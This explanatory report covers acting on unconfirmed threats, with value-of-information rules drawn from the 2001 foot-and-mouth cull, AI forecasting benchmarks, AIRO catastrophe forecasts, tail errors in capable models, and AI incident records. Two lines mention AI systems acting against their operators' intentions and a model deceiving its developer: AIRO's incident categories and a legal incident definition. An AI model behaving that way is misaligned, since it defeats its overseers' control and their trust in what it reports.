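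But it is not true in general. In one of Epstein's counterexamples, a firm must order machinery before it hires workers, and learns something about the price of its product in between. If machinery and workers are hard to substitute for each other, the prospect of news can make the firm order more machinery, because it would need the machinery to expand if the news were good. In another, a saver will learn more about future returns. Better information can make him save more or less now, depending on his risk aversion.

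Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think economists have overstated the importance of these exceptions. They argue that ordering more machinery can be the flexible choice for Epstein's firm, and that the real exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice.

For a single herd the choice is all or nothing, so Epstein's first result applies. A national response also includes spending that resembles the machinery. Money spent on ordering vaccine or training extra slaughter teams cannot be recovered, but it gives officials more options the following week. The prospect of learning can therefore be a reason both to spend more on preparation and to kill fewer animals.

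### A rule for acting unconfirmed

*Value of information* is how much better the outcome would be, on average, if the decision-maker learned something before choosing. If no possible answer would change the choice, the information has no value.

Suppose a forecast warns of a threat, a perfect test will later show whether the threat is real, and an irreversible action would stop it completely. Whether to wait for the test depends on three numbers: *p*, the probability that the forecast is right; *C*, the loss caused by the action; and *D*, the extra harm that a real threat would do during the wait.

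- Acting now costs C, whether or not the threat is real.
- Waiting costs nothing if the forecast is wrong. If it is right, the harm D happens and then the action still has to be paid for. On average that is p(C + D).

Acting now is cheaper if C is less than p(C + D), which means:

act without confirmation only if p > C / (C + D)

This assumes that acting on a confirmed threat after the wait still prevents more harm than it causes.

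Suppose the action costs 100, and the threat has done harm of 50 so far, with the total doubling every eight days. The harm grows by about 4.5 in one day, by 50 in eight days and by 350 in 24 days. The last column assumes instead that the decision-maker can undo the action at a cost of 5 if the test is negative.

| Time until the test result | Extra harm during the wait | Act now if p is above | Act now if p is above, when the action can be undone for 5 |
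|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 8 days | 50 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 24 days | 350 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

If a test takes a day, waiting is better unless the forecast is almost certain to be right. If it takes 24 days, a one-in-four chance is enough to justify acting. The threshold in the last column is lower because the loss from a false alarm is only 5, which makes the formula 5 / (5 + D). With an eight-day test, a 10 per cent chance is too low to justify an irreversible action but just high enough to justify a reversible one.

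The formula leaves out the total harm the threat would do if nobody ever acted. If the test will arrive in time to prevent the worst outcome, only the harm during the wait counts, though people who argue for immediate action often stress how bad that outcome would be.

If each farm lost in 2001 counts as 1, C is 1 for a neighbouring farm. At King's 17 per cent, the rule gives the familiar break-even point of about five other farms lost for each infected neighbour, although D counts only the losses that waiting causes. At the 2 per cent that Chis Ster and Ferguson later estimated, the break-even point is 49 farms.

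Those losses include every later infection that follows from the delay. Suppose waiting a few days lets the virus reach one more farm. If each case leads to 0.8 new ones, the chain eventually infects five farms, and at 17 per cent the decision is borderline. If each case leads to 0.55 new ones, the chain infects about two farms and waiting is better. If the epidemic is growing, the chain keeps growing too, and culling at once is much easier to defend. D therefore depends on whether the epidemic had begun to shrink, which was disputed.

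Ferguson later defended the cull by saying that it removed healthy animals that the virus might otherwise have reached. Testing a neighbouring farm could not have confirmed that risk, because a test shows only whether animals are infected now. The useful evidence for judging it would have been whether infections were still rising.

### Tests that make mistakes

Real tests are not perfect. Suppose the eight-day test misses 10 per cent of real threats and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases without one. If it misses a real threat, nobody acts and the total loss is 1,000. If the forecast has an even chance of being right, the results of waiting are as follows.

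| What happens | Chance | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat is real and the test finds it | 0.45 | 150 | 67.5 |
| Threat is real and the test misses it | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| No threat, but a false alarm | 0.025 | 100 | 2.5 |
| No threat, and a negative test | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 120 |

The expected loss from acting now is 100. Waiting would reduce it to 75 if the test were perfect, but with this test waiting raises it to 120, so acting now is better. Missed threats account for almost all of the increase from 75 to 120, although they occur in only one case in twenty. The test's errors also lower the probability of a threat above which acting now is better, from 0.67 to 0.41.

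A second test is one way to make waiting better than acting now. If officials run it only after a negative first test, and it takes another eight days, the average loss from waiting falls to about 89. If they run both tests at once and act when either is positive, it falls to about 84.

But this assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. In 2001, repeating the virus test on a sample from healed blisters would probably have given the same wrong result, so a blood test for antibodies would have been a better second test.

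A single negative result is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the example, the threat still has a 9.5 per cent chance of being real after a negative test, so the expected loss from not acting is about 95, only just less than the loss from acting. Officials who stand down after one negative result should keep monitoring, particularly if it takes few resources.

### Buying time

A holding action reduces the harm done while waiting for confirmation. Suppose a movement ban costs 10 over eight days and halves the harm during that time, from 50 to 25. If a perfect test is available at the end of the eight days, the best policy is to impose the ban and wait when p is between 0.4 and 0.72. Below 0.4 the ban is not worth imposing, and above 0.72 it is better to take the irreversible action without a test.

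The ban does more harm the longer it lasts. The welfare slaughter of 2001 was part of that harm, so a holding action is a good way to gain a few weeks but a much more harmful way to gain several months.

Officials also need to wait long enough to see whether a measure is working. *Parallels, differences and lessons*, which compares the 2001 epidemic with COVID-19, notes that the effects of any measure in 2001 could not show for at least one incubation period. Yet the public saw every rise in cases as a failure to act firmly and pressed hard for firmer measures. A minister who imposes a ban should probably announce in advance when the first meaningful figures will arrive, because otherwise people will see the delay as failure.

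Officials can also start an irreversible programme and stop it if the test is negative. If a quarter of the cost falls in the first eight days, and starting early prevents half of the harm during the wait, the threshold is 0.5, compared with 0.67 for doing everything at once. This is closer to the choice in 2001, since ministers could have stopped the cull after a week and spared the herds not yet killed.

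### Calculations for epidemics

Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, calculated what better information would be worth in a future British outbreak. They used the Cambridge and Edinburgh model with three transmission kernels: one with mostly short-range spread, one estimated from 2001, and one with more long-range spread. For each kernel, they calculated the value of livestock lost under four culling policies.

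| Farms culled | Short-range spread (£ million) | Spread as in 2001 (£ million) | Long-range spread (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected only | 85 | 5,129 | 284 |
| Infected and dangerous contacts | 55 | 1,901 | 221 |
| Infected, dangerous contacts and contiguous | 82 | 1,162 | about 378 |
| Infected, dangerous contacts and all within 3 km | 260 | 2,538 | 382 |

(The published table gives 221 for the contiguous cull under long-range spread, which appears to be a misprint. The averages in the paper work only if the figure is about 378.)

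Culling dangerous contacts is best under two of the three kernels, but it does so badly if the virus spreads as it did in 2001 that the contiguous cull has the lowest average cost. If the 2001 kernel has a probability of a half and the others a quarter each, the contiguous cull costs £696 million on average. Knowing the right kernel in advance would reduce the average to £650 million. The difference of £46 million is the *expected value of perfect information*. If all three kernels are equally likely, it is £61 million, or about 11 per cent of the cost.

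Officials would not have that information on the first day, so Shea and colleagues also tried a plan with a single chance to change policy after a month. They assumed that by then officials would know the right kernel and that changing policy would cost nothing. With equal probabilities, the best plan was to start with dangerous contacts only and change if necessary, which saved £20 million, a third of the value of perfect information. With more weight on the 2001 kernel, a month was too long to wait, so the best plan was to start with the contiguous cull, and the chance to change saved less than £1 million.

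Britain roughly followed the first of these plans. It culled dangerous contacts for about a month and then began culling contiguous farms too. But nobody had planned the first month as a test of which policy was needed.

The study also leaves out the main uncertainty in the 2001 dispute, which was whether the contiguous cull was needed at all. All three kernels have the same total force of infection, so none of them represents an epidemic that the movement ban has already slowed. The £46 million and £61 million are the value of learning how far the virus travels, and learning whether the cull was needed could have been worth much more or much less.

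Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, simulated a generic livestock disease among 1,000 farms to find when to start control. The outbreak began on one farm, and each case initially led to 1.5 new ones. Officials could vaccinate once, and each vaccinated farm counted as 0.8 of a lost farm. On average, the best time to vaccinate was day 40.

There were two reasons to wait, which the team examined separately. Some outbreaks die out by themselves, and even when officials knew exactly how contagious the disease was, the best day to start was day 30. Estimates also improve with time. Among outbreaks that lasted at least 50 days, and so could not die out early, the best day to start was day 28.

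They then designed an algorithm for a single outbreak. Each week it estimates the rate of spread from the cases so far, then simulates the outbreak many times with vaccination now and at various later dates. In the simulations, officials who wait also learn from the new cases. If vaccinating now is cheapest, the algorithm recommends it. Otherwise, officials wait a week and run it again. In one example it recommended waiting until day 29.

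The team compared this with fixed rules, such as acting after 15 days or once eight farms had been infected. The algorithm had a lower average cost and led to fewer major outbreaks. This was expected, because it is designed to minimise average cost and the simulated outbreaks follow its assumptions. But expensive outbreaks were more often very expensive under the algorithm than under the fixed rules, so a government that mainly fears a disaster might not choose the algorithm.

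These results do not transfer easily to Britain in 2001. The model treats vaccination as expensive, which favours waiting. In the model, an outbreak that starts on one farm has about a two-in-three chance of dying out. But at least 57 farms had the virus by the time vets discovered it in Britain, and the chance of an outbreak dying out from that many farms would be less than one in a billion. The only reason left to wait was to learn more, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that early action is better when learning is slow.

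Probert and colleagues provide some evidence that officials could have learned a lot by waiting a week in early March 2001. With the data available on 5 March, their model gave overlapping forecasts for the four best policies, including the mildest, which was to cull only infected farms and dangerous contacts. The overlap would have been a reasonable argument for choosing the mildest policy, but with complete data that policy looked very poor. By 12 March the forecasts had begun to separate, as the model's map of undetected infections improved.

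In Miyazaki, Japan, where 290 farms were infected in 2010, the same method identified the three best policies by the second week, although its forecasts of the total were still poor. The outbreak was mostly in one place, so there was less to find out.

According to the model, waiting another week after 23 March would have helped little, since its ranking of the culling policies had already settled. But infections were probably peaking at about that time, and evidence of the peak would have started to appear in the following week's case reports. A model can estimate the value of resolving only the uncertainties it includes, so vets might still have found that week very informative.

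### Who pays

The rule adds up all losses as if one person bore them. In 2001, the owner of a healthy herd bore much of the loss from a mistaken cull, while the loss from a mistaken delay would have fallen on farmers elsewhere whose animals caught the disease. Compensation covers the market price of the animals but not the years spent breeding them. If the true loss to the owner is 300 instead of 100, the eight-day threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.86.

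The best policy also depends on what officials are trying to minimise. In *Decision-making for foot-and-mouth disease control*, Probert, Shea and colleagues (2016) ran the same imaginary outbreak in Cumbria, with 7,837 farms, through five models and compared seven policies against 15 objectives. Vaccinating cattle within ten kilometres and later killing them was good for ending the outbreak quickly, which would please exporters. But in one of the models its median cost was £126 million, compared with £3 million if the vaccinated cattle lived. Culling only infected farms often had a low typical cost, but it did badly when the team judged policies by their worst outcomes.

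Vaccinating within ten kilometres and letting the cattle live did well on every measure in all five models. When one policy does well in every model, there is little reason to spend time settling the differences between the models. Probert and colleagues describe learning as a means to an end, and warn that it is dangerous to delay other work in an outbreak to resolve an uncertainty that would not change the decision.

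For human diseases, waiting can also mean withholding treatment from people who need it. Thompson and colleagues recognise this, but their algorithm can represent it only as another cost.

### When there is no later chance

The rule assumes that action will still work after the test, which is not always true. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) gives the example of a polluted lake. If the pollution continues beyond some critical point, another species may replace the trout, which then do not return even after the water is clean. The authorities can allow pollution again if controls prove unnecessary, but they cannot bring back the trout if they wait too long, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to act early.

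In the numerical example, suppose the chance to act disappears before the test result arrives. Waiting then results in a loss of 1,000 whenever the threat is real, and acting is better if p is above 0.1. The Precautionary Principle rests on similar reasoning. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) discuss the principle as a response to risks that people expect to understand better over time, a kind of risk for which existing theory offered few good rules.

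The principle is hard to apply to the cull because both culling and waiting could do irreversible damage. Britain also faced no deadline of this kind in late March 2001. If the epidemic was still growing, a week's delay would have made the cull larger and more expensive, but the cull would still have been possible. People who want drastic action have an incentive to say that this is the last chance, so they should have to explain what will become impossible and when. At a threshold of 0.1, acting on every alarm can break even when nine out of ten are false, but the nine unnecessary actions still do harm.

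### Where the probability comes from

The most serious objection is that p, the probability of the threat, often comes from the model whose reliability is in doubt. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9, but there is only a 60 per cent chance that the model is sound, and if it isn't, the probability is 0.2. The overall probability is then 0.62, which, with an eight-day test, changes the decision from acting to waiting.

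D usually comes from the same model as the probability, and the errors in the two tend to go in the same direction. A model that overstates how fast a disease spreads will make the threat look more likely and waiting look more harmful. If the harm in the example really doubles every 16 days instead of every eight, the threshold for acting rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Correcting both errors turns a clear case for acting, with a probability of 0.9 against a threshold of 0.67, into a clear case for waiting, with a probability of 0.62 against a threshold of 0.83.

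Decision-makers do not always need a precise estimate of p. They can calculate the threshold first and then check whether all reasonable estimates of p fall on the same side of it. If they do, decision-makers can decide before settling the dispute about the model. If they don't, an independent check is worthwhile, and it should test the assumption that most affects both p and the threshold. In March 2001 that assumption was the rate of spread after the movement ban.

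Thompson and colleagues add that waiting gives officials a chance to collect evidence against a mistaken starting assumption, though this helps only if they are willing to change their minds. Officials can also improve their estimate of p by checking how often the forecaster has been right before. The modellers of 2001 had no such record for an epidemic like that one, but an AI system that makes thousands of forecasts can build one fairly quickly.

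## How well automated forecasters score

AI forecasters answer hundreds of questions in a season, and the people who set the questions can score most of the answers within months. On those questions, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. The AI systems' record is much weaker evidence of how well they forecast rare disasters or fast-growing numbers, which are the forecasts officials would most want in an emergency.

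### From a question to a probability

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with a search engine and instructions for using it. If asked whether regulators will suspend a robotaxi service within three months, for example, the system splits the question into smaller ones, such as how often regulators have suspended similar services and whether an investigation is open. It searches for information on each, discards pages that are old or irrelevant, and reasons from the rest to estimate a probability.

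Most of the better systems then combine several forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system that led that benchmark in July 2026, built by the company Cassi AI, collects forecasts from several models and has another model read their reasoning and settle on a final number. Combining forecasts limits the effect of one bad answer. If three models give 10, 15 and 60 per cent, their median is 15. Some bots in the tournaments covered by Metaculus' *FutureEval* also correct their probabilities for past overconfidence and cap them so they never get too close to 0 or 100 per cent. A cap is sensible on ordinary questions, but it makes a bot useless for estimating a risk of one in ten thousand.

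Automated forecasters' main advantage is the amount they can read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one tournament question, an agent built by Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also writes that agents cannot open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. A year earlier, he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

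### Two scoring rules

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster who gives the robotaxi suspension a 15 per cent chance scores 0.15² = 0.0225 if it does not happen and 0.85² = 0.7225 if it does. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

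Forecasters do best under this rule by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is 15 per cent, someone who says 15 per cent scores 0.1275 on average, while someone who says either 0 or 30 per cent scores 0.15. According to a Metaculus review, the best model on ForecastBench averaged 0.101 in October 2025, while *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, averaged 0.081. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of 72 per cent would score about 0.08.

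Officials often need a forecast of a quantity, such as how many farms will be infected next week. The standard measure for these forecasts is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For every possible threshold, it calculates the Brier score for the question "will the total be above this?", then adds up the scores.

In an invented example, forecaster A gives even chances to 100 and 200 infected farms, forecaster B gives even chances to 100 and 1,000, and the total turns out to be 100. At each of the 100 thresholds from 100 to 199, A gave a 50 per cent chance that the total would be higher. Each threshold adds 0.25 to A's score, which comes to 25. B gave the same 50 per cent chance at 900 thresholds, so B scores 225.

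| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on "more than 150 farms?", if 100 are infected | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CRPS if 100 farms are infected | 25 | 225 |
| CRPS if 1,000 farms are infected | 825 | 225 |

Scoring the yes-or-no question does not distinguish between the two forecasters, although B's upper estimate was five times A's. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does, and it penalises A heavily when the outcome is much worse than A allowed for.

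### Level with people on ordinary questions

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* are templates that the organisers fill in with public statistics on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. *Market questions* come from prediction platforms, where people have already bet or voted on the answer. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

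The Forecasting Research Institute described the overall result as likely parity. Its test gave Cassi's system a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, and a small one could still exist.

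For its human comparison, the institute extrapolates from superforecasters' predictions that it last collected in 2024. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, raised two objections in *Not So Fast*. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a database, so they test judgement less than the label suggests. An AI system may also simply be copying the market. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices.

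Copying the market is a good way to be accurate when a market exists. But part of the system's accuracy then comes from the people who traded, and in a new emergency there may be no such people. In March 2001, for example, there was no market on whether foot-and-mouth infections had already peaked.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals won clearly in three of the first four seasons, but the gap has since nearly closed.

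| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave to what happened. A gap of 20 points is like giving the eventual answer 57 per cent when the professionals gave it 70, and a gap of 0.26 is like giving it 69.8. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer p-value of 0.935, so a gap as small as 0.26 points would be unremarkable between two equally good teams.

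The summer figure is for a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so combining many forecasts does not help much if most of them are poor. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places on the combined leaderboard, down from nine in the spring.

Metaculus questions are mostly about events due within a few months. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that would be settled by the end of May, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Both benchmarks therefore show that AI systems are good at ordinary questions that are settled soon. An official deciding whether to suspend a service could reasonably use AI systems for questions like whether a regulator will publish its findings by a given date.

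### AIRO's weekly forecasts of catastrophe

In September 2026 the institute began publishing much more ambitious forecasts on its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of the probabilities that AI models give to catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains how it works. The institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests, and allows only one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

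The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects weekly forecasts from four models. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

AIRO defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. It also forecasts smaller harms, including human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions. An event can reach each severity threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, which treats each death as equal to $2.2 million. The world could therefore cross this threshold through economic damage, without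 mass death.

The table shows the medians from 10 September 2026 beside the answers the institute's expert panel gave to a similar question in May and June.

| Horizon | Catastrophe caused by AI, four models | Catastrophe caused by AI, experts | Any catastrophe, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

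The models and the experts are fairly close for 2030, but for 2050 the models' median forecast is 6 per cent, three times the experts' figure. The models' 2050 forecasts range from 1.5 per cent (Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra). The two in between must both be at least about 4.5 per cent to produce that median, so Opus 5 is well below the other three and much closer to the experts. Because AIRO uses the median, the published figure would be the same if Opus 5 had forecast 0.1 per cent.

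Similar answers from three of the four models are weaker evidence than they look, because all four models come from two companies and could read the same web pages, much as the modelling teams of 2001 worked from the same case records. The median could also jump when a new model replaces an old one, and readers might mistake this for a change in the world.

The forecasts for different dates imply that the annual risk will rise steeply, from 0.01 per cent in the first 12 months to an average of about 0.14 per cent from then until the end of 2030. That may be right if AI systems become much more capable. AIRO asks the models about this, and in September they expected the highest score on the capabilities index to reach 176 by March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the probability it gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about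 1.4.

### Why nobody can mark these forecasts

If no catastrophe happens by 2050, a forecast of 6 per cent will have a Brier score of 0.0036 and one of 2 per cent a score of 0.0004. The lower forecast scores better whenever nothing happens, even if the higher one was closer to the true chance. Telling a true risk of 2 per cent from one of 6 per cent with reasonable confidence would take around 150 independent forecasts of the same kind, and the 2050 question provides only one. The 12-month figure is even harder to test. If the real risk were one in a thousand a year, ten times AIRO's figure, the next ten years would still almost certainly pass without a catastrophe.

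But a tenfold error would matter a great deal to a decision. Under the threshold rule, a probability of 0.47 per cent justifies an irreversible action without confirmation only if waiting would do more than 200 times as much harm as the action. If the true probability is 4.7 per cent, the ratio falls to about 20.

The Forecasting Research Institute defends the forecasts mainly with the benchmark results. It argues that if AI systems now match superforecasters, there is some basis for thinking that AI forecasting may be as good as any available. It also points out that models can answer many more questions than people can without tiring, and can update their answers as the news changes. But it calls the forecasts a supplement to asking people, describes those that depend on policy choices as preliminary, and acknowledges that AIRO's forecasts differ from those the models have been tested on.

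Benchmark questions are about fairly common events, so past cases can provide a base rate. No AI system has ever killed 10 per cent of the world's population, so models forecasting that event have to rely on arguments, many of them by people who disagree widely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 per cent, far above the forecasts of either the models or the expert panel.

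Still, AIRO records probabilities publicly and in advance, which the 2001 modellers seldom did. Over a few years, people could check its six-month and one-year forecasts of smaller incidents, if reliable counts of those incidents exist.

### Growth that reverses

Four months before AIRO's launch, researchers at the same institute reported that more capable models made worse forecasts than less capable ones on series that grow faster and faster and then turn (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026, *Is Capability a Liability?*).

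Their clearest test used 50 synthetic epidemics from a standard epidemic model, in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention cut transmission by 30 to 70 per cent. The researchers showed each language model the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. Each forecast gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

The team then ranked 27 models by capability and by CRPS. The *rank correlation* between the two was −0.62, on a scale from +1 if more capable models always forecast better to −1 if they always forecast worse.

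The error was mostly in the upper tail. More capable models raised the top of their range to follow the exponential growth, while the bottom stayed about where it was. An epidemic that doubles every ten days would be two million times larger after 210 days if nothing stopped it, so a range that follows the trend soon becomes absurd. When cases began to fall, these models were in the same position as forecaster B.

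In a control experiment, where the series grew in a straight line and then dropped, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. The paper's appendices give +0.52 in one place and describe the result as null in another, but no version shows more capable models doing worse. In a further test with a permanent drop, the correlation was +0.70. A sudden fall alone therefore does not cause the problem, and accelerating growth before the fall seems to be necessary.

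The team found the same pattern in real data, then tested whether telling the models what the numbers represented would help. The second column gives results with unlabelled numbers.

| Series | Rank correlation between capability and accuracy | Effect of naming the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic epidemics | −0.62 | Weaker pattern |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 | Reversed, to +0.39 |
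| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | Weaker pattern |
| US house prices, 2003–06 bubble | −0.67 | Pattern disappeared |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | −0.59 | No effect |

The measles data are the most useful because the researchers did not choose seasons in which they knew the models would fail. The data cover 1,339 seasons in individual states from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64), had no advantage at eight weeks, and did worse from 12 weeks on. When the prompt added that the numbers described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08 among the models that completed both versions. Influenza, which overshoots much less, showed no such pattern.

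Naming the country and the start date may have helped with COVID-19 partly because the pandemic was in the models' training data. They would not have that advantage with a new disease or a new kind of AI incident. Knowledge of an event is also not always enough. Models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 questions about the hyperinflation episodes, yet naming the episodes did not improve the forecasts. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it followed the trend and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

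None of this showed up in yes-or-no scoring. Merrill and colleagues also had the models forecast the progress of civilisations in a computer strategy game, then converted the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers about whether a quantity would end above a typical value. More capable models were better at judging whether a quantity would be high (the correlation with capability was +0.50 on the Brier score) but worse at judging how high it might get (−0.51 on CRPS).

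They recommend scoring the tails, either with CRPS or with Brier scores at several high thresholds. The Brier scores may not be enough, because more capable models still scored better on measles at a threshold that only a tenth of outcomes exceeded. Testers would therefore need thresholds higher than almost anything that has happened. The institute planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

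Most of the models' forecasts for measles at 16 weeks were too low. The true number was below the top of their range only 21 per cent of the time, when it should have been 90 per cent. The more capable models came closer to 90 per cent, but their average scores were worse because a few of their forecasts were enormously too high. An official could catch some of these by checking whether the upper estimate exceeds the number of people, farms or vehicles that exist.

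The 29 models in the study were also older than the four AIRO uses. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6 and scored from 114 to 155 on the capabilities index. Later models may not have the same fault, but the most capable models in the study were among the worst, and there was no sign of the fault easing as capability rose.

An experiment with the open model Llama 3.1 suggests that both a model's size and the training that makes a raw model into an assistant contribute to forecast errors. On epidemics that turned, this training made the error at least ten times as large in 41 per cent of cases for the smaller version and 63 per cent for the larger.

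The tests also differ from real use because the models had no web search, and most of them ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. More reasoning might not help much, though. When the team let three of the most capable models reason more on part of the measles data, the long-range results hardly changed.

In an emergency, whether a forecast's worst errors are too high or too low matters more than how often they occur. Early forecasts in 2001 also allowed for an epidemic much larger than the one that followed. If reports of harm from an AI product were doubling every fortnight, a forecast that continued the trend would exaggerate the harm from waiting. An official should ask what would stop the growth and whether the forecast allows for it.

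### Forecasting cyberattacks from the news

While Merrill and colleagues tested how large a harm might become, *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (Fesenko, Garra and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether AI could predict which organisations would suffer a cyberattack within 30 days. The study covers cyberattacks in general, most of which have nothing to do with AI systems.

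For each organisation, the system searches a large archive of news articles and podcast transcripts with six questions, such as whether the organisation's country is in conflict with another. It gives the five most relevant passages for each question from the previous nine months to a language model, Llama 2. It then passes the model's internal numerical representation of the text to a smaller program, rather than asking the model for a probability. The smaller program has learned from past incidents which representations tend to come before an attack. The team chose an old model because its training data ended before the 2024 and 2025 incidents used in the test.

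The study measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen victim a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-victim. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Forecasts from news alone scored 71.4 per cent, and those from technical signs of poor security, such as misconfigured servers, scored 77.5 per cent. Combining the two raised the score to 81.3 per cent. News was most useful for predicting attacks by states and activists, and less useful for attacks by criminals seeking money.

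A simple program given only the organisations' names scored 81.5 per cent, because words like "hospital" and "university" are common in the names of reported victims. The system could therefore have seemed to forecast attacks when it was only recognising the kinds of organisation that report them. To prevent this, the team chose non-victims with similar names and added organisations that had been attacked at some other time.

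Fesenko and colleagues plot false alarms against correct warnings but do not choose a single false-alarm rate. They say the true rate may be lower than it appears, because some apparent false alarms could be unreported attacks. A more serious problem for users is that victims made up 42 per cent of the records, far more than in any real month.

A system with an AUC of 81 per cent could catch roughly 70 per cent of victims while wrongly flagging 25 per cent of the other organisations. With the study's mix of victims and non-victims, about two warnings in three would be right. If only one organisation in a hundred were attacked each month, the system would correctly flag 70 out of 10,000 organisations and wrongly flag 2,475, so only about one warning in 36 would be right. That accuracy is good enough for deciding whose software to patch first, but not for ordering organisations to disconnect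 their networks.

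## What AI incident records can confirm, and how soon

Vets in 2001 could check a doubtful diagnosis by sending samples to the Pirbright laboratory. There is no equivalent test for whether an AI system has started to cause the harm that a forecast predicted. The nearest substitute is a record of incidents from the press, a regulator or the company that runs the system. Such records can often show that a harm has occurred, but they are much less reliable for judging whether it is becoming more common, and even less reliable for establishing that it has not occurred.

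### Where the records come from

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news stories about harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a story, and editors group stories about the same event into a numbered entry. The database had 1,200 entries in October 2025, and entry numbers had passed 1,690 by September 2026. Some of the new entries describe old events. One from 16 September 2026 is based on an October 2022 news story about a Kansas police lieutenant who tracked his estranged wife with a licence-plate reader system. Another covers a knife attack on three small boys in Zurich in October 2024. Few outsiders could have known that AI was involved until the attacker's indictment described how he had used ChatGPT.

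The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also collects news reports, but leaves in many more duplicates and general articles. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, and three individual cases remained after they removed the duplicates and general articles.

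By law, every company that tests self-driving cars on California's public roads must report each collision to regulators within ten days, and must also report how many miles its cars have driven. Companies that run AI services also monitor their own services, through automated alerts and complaints from staff and customers.

### Whether a near miss counts

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how these bodies define an incident. The definitions differ most over events that could have caused harm but did not.

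| Definition | Does a near miss count? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes |
| AIAAIC Repository, another public collection | Yes, if the event could cause harm |
| OECD | No, though its monitor also lists "hazards" |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No |
| California and New York, "critical safety incident" | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe |

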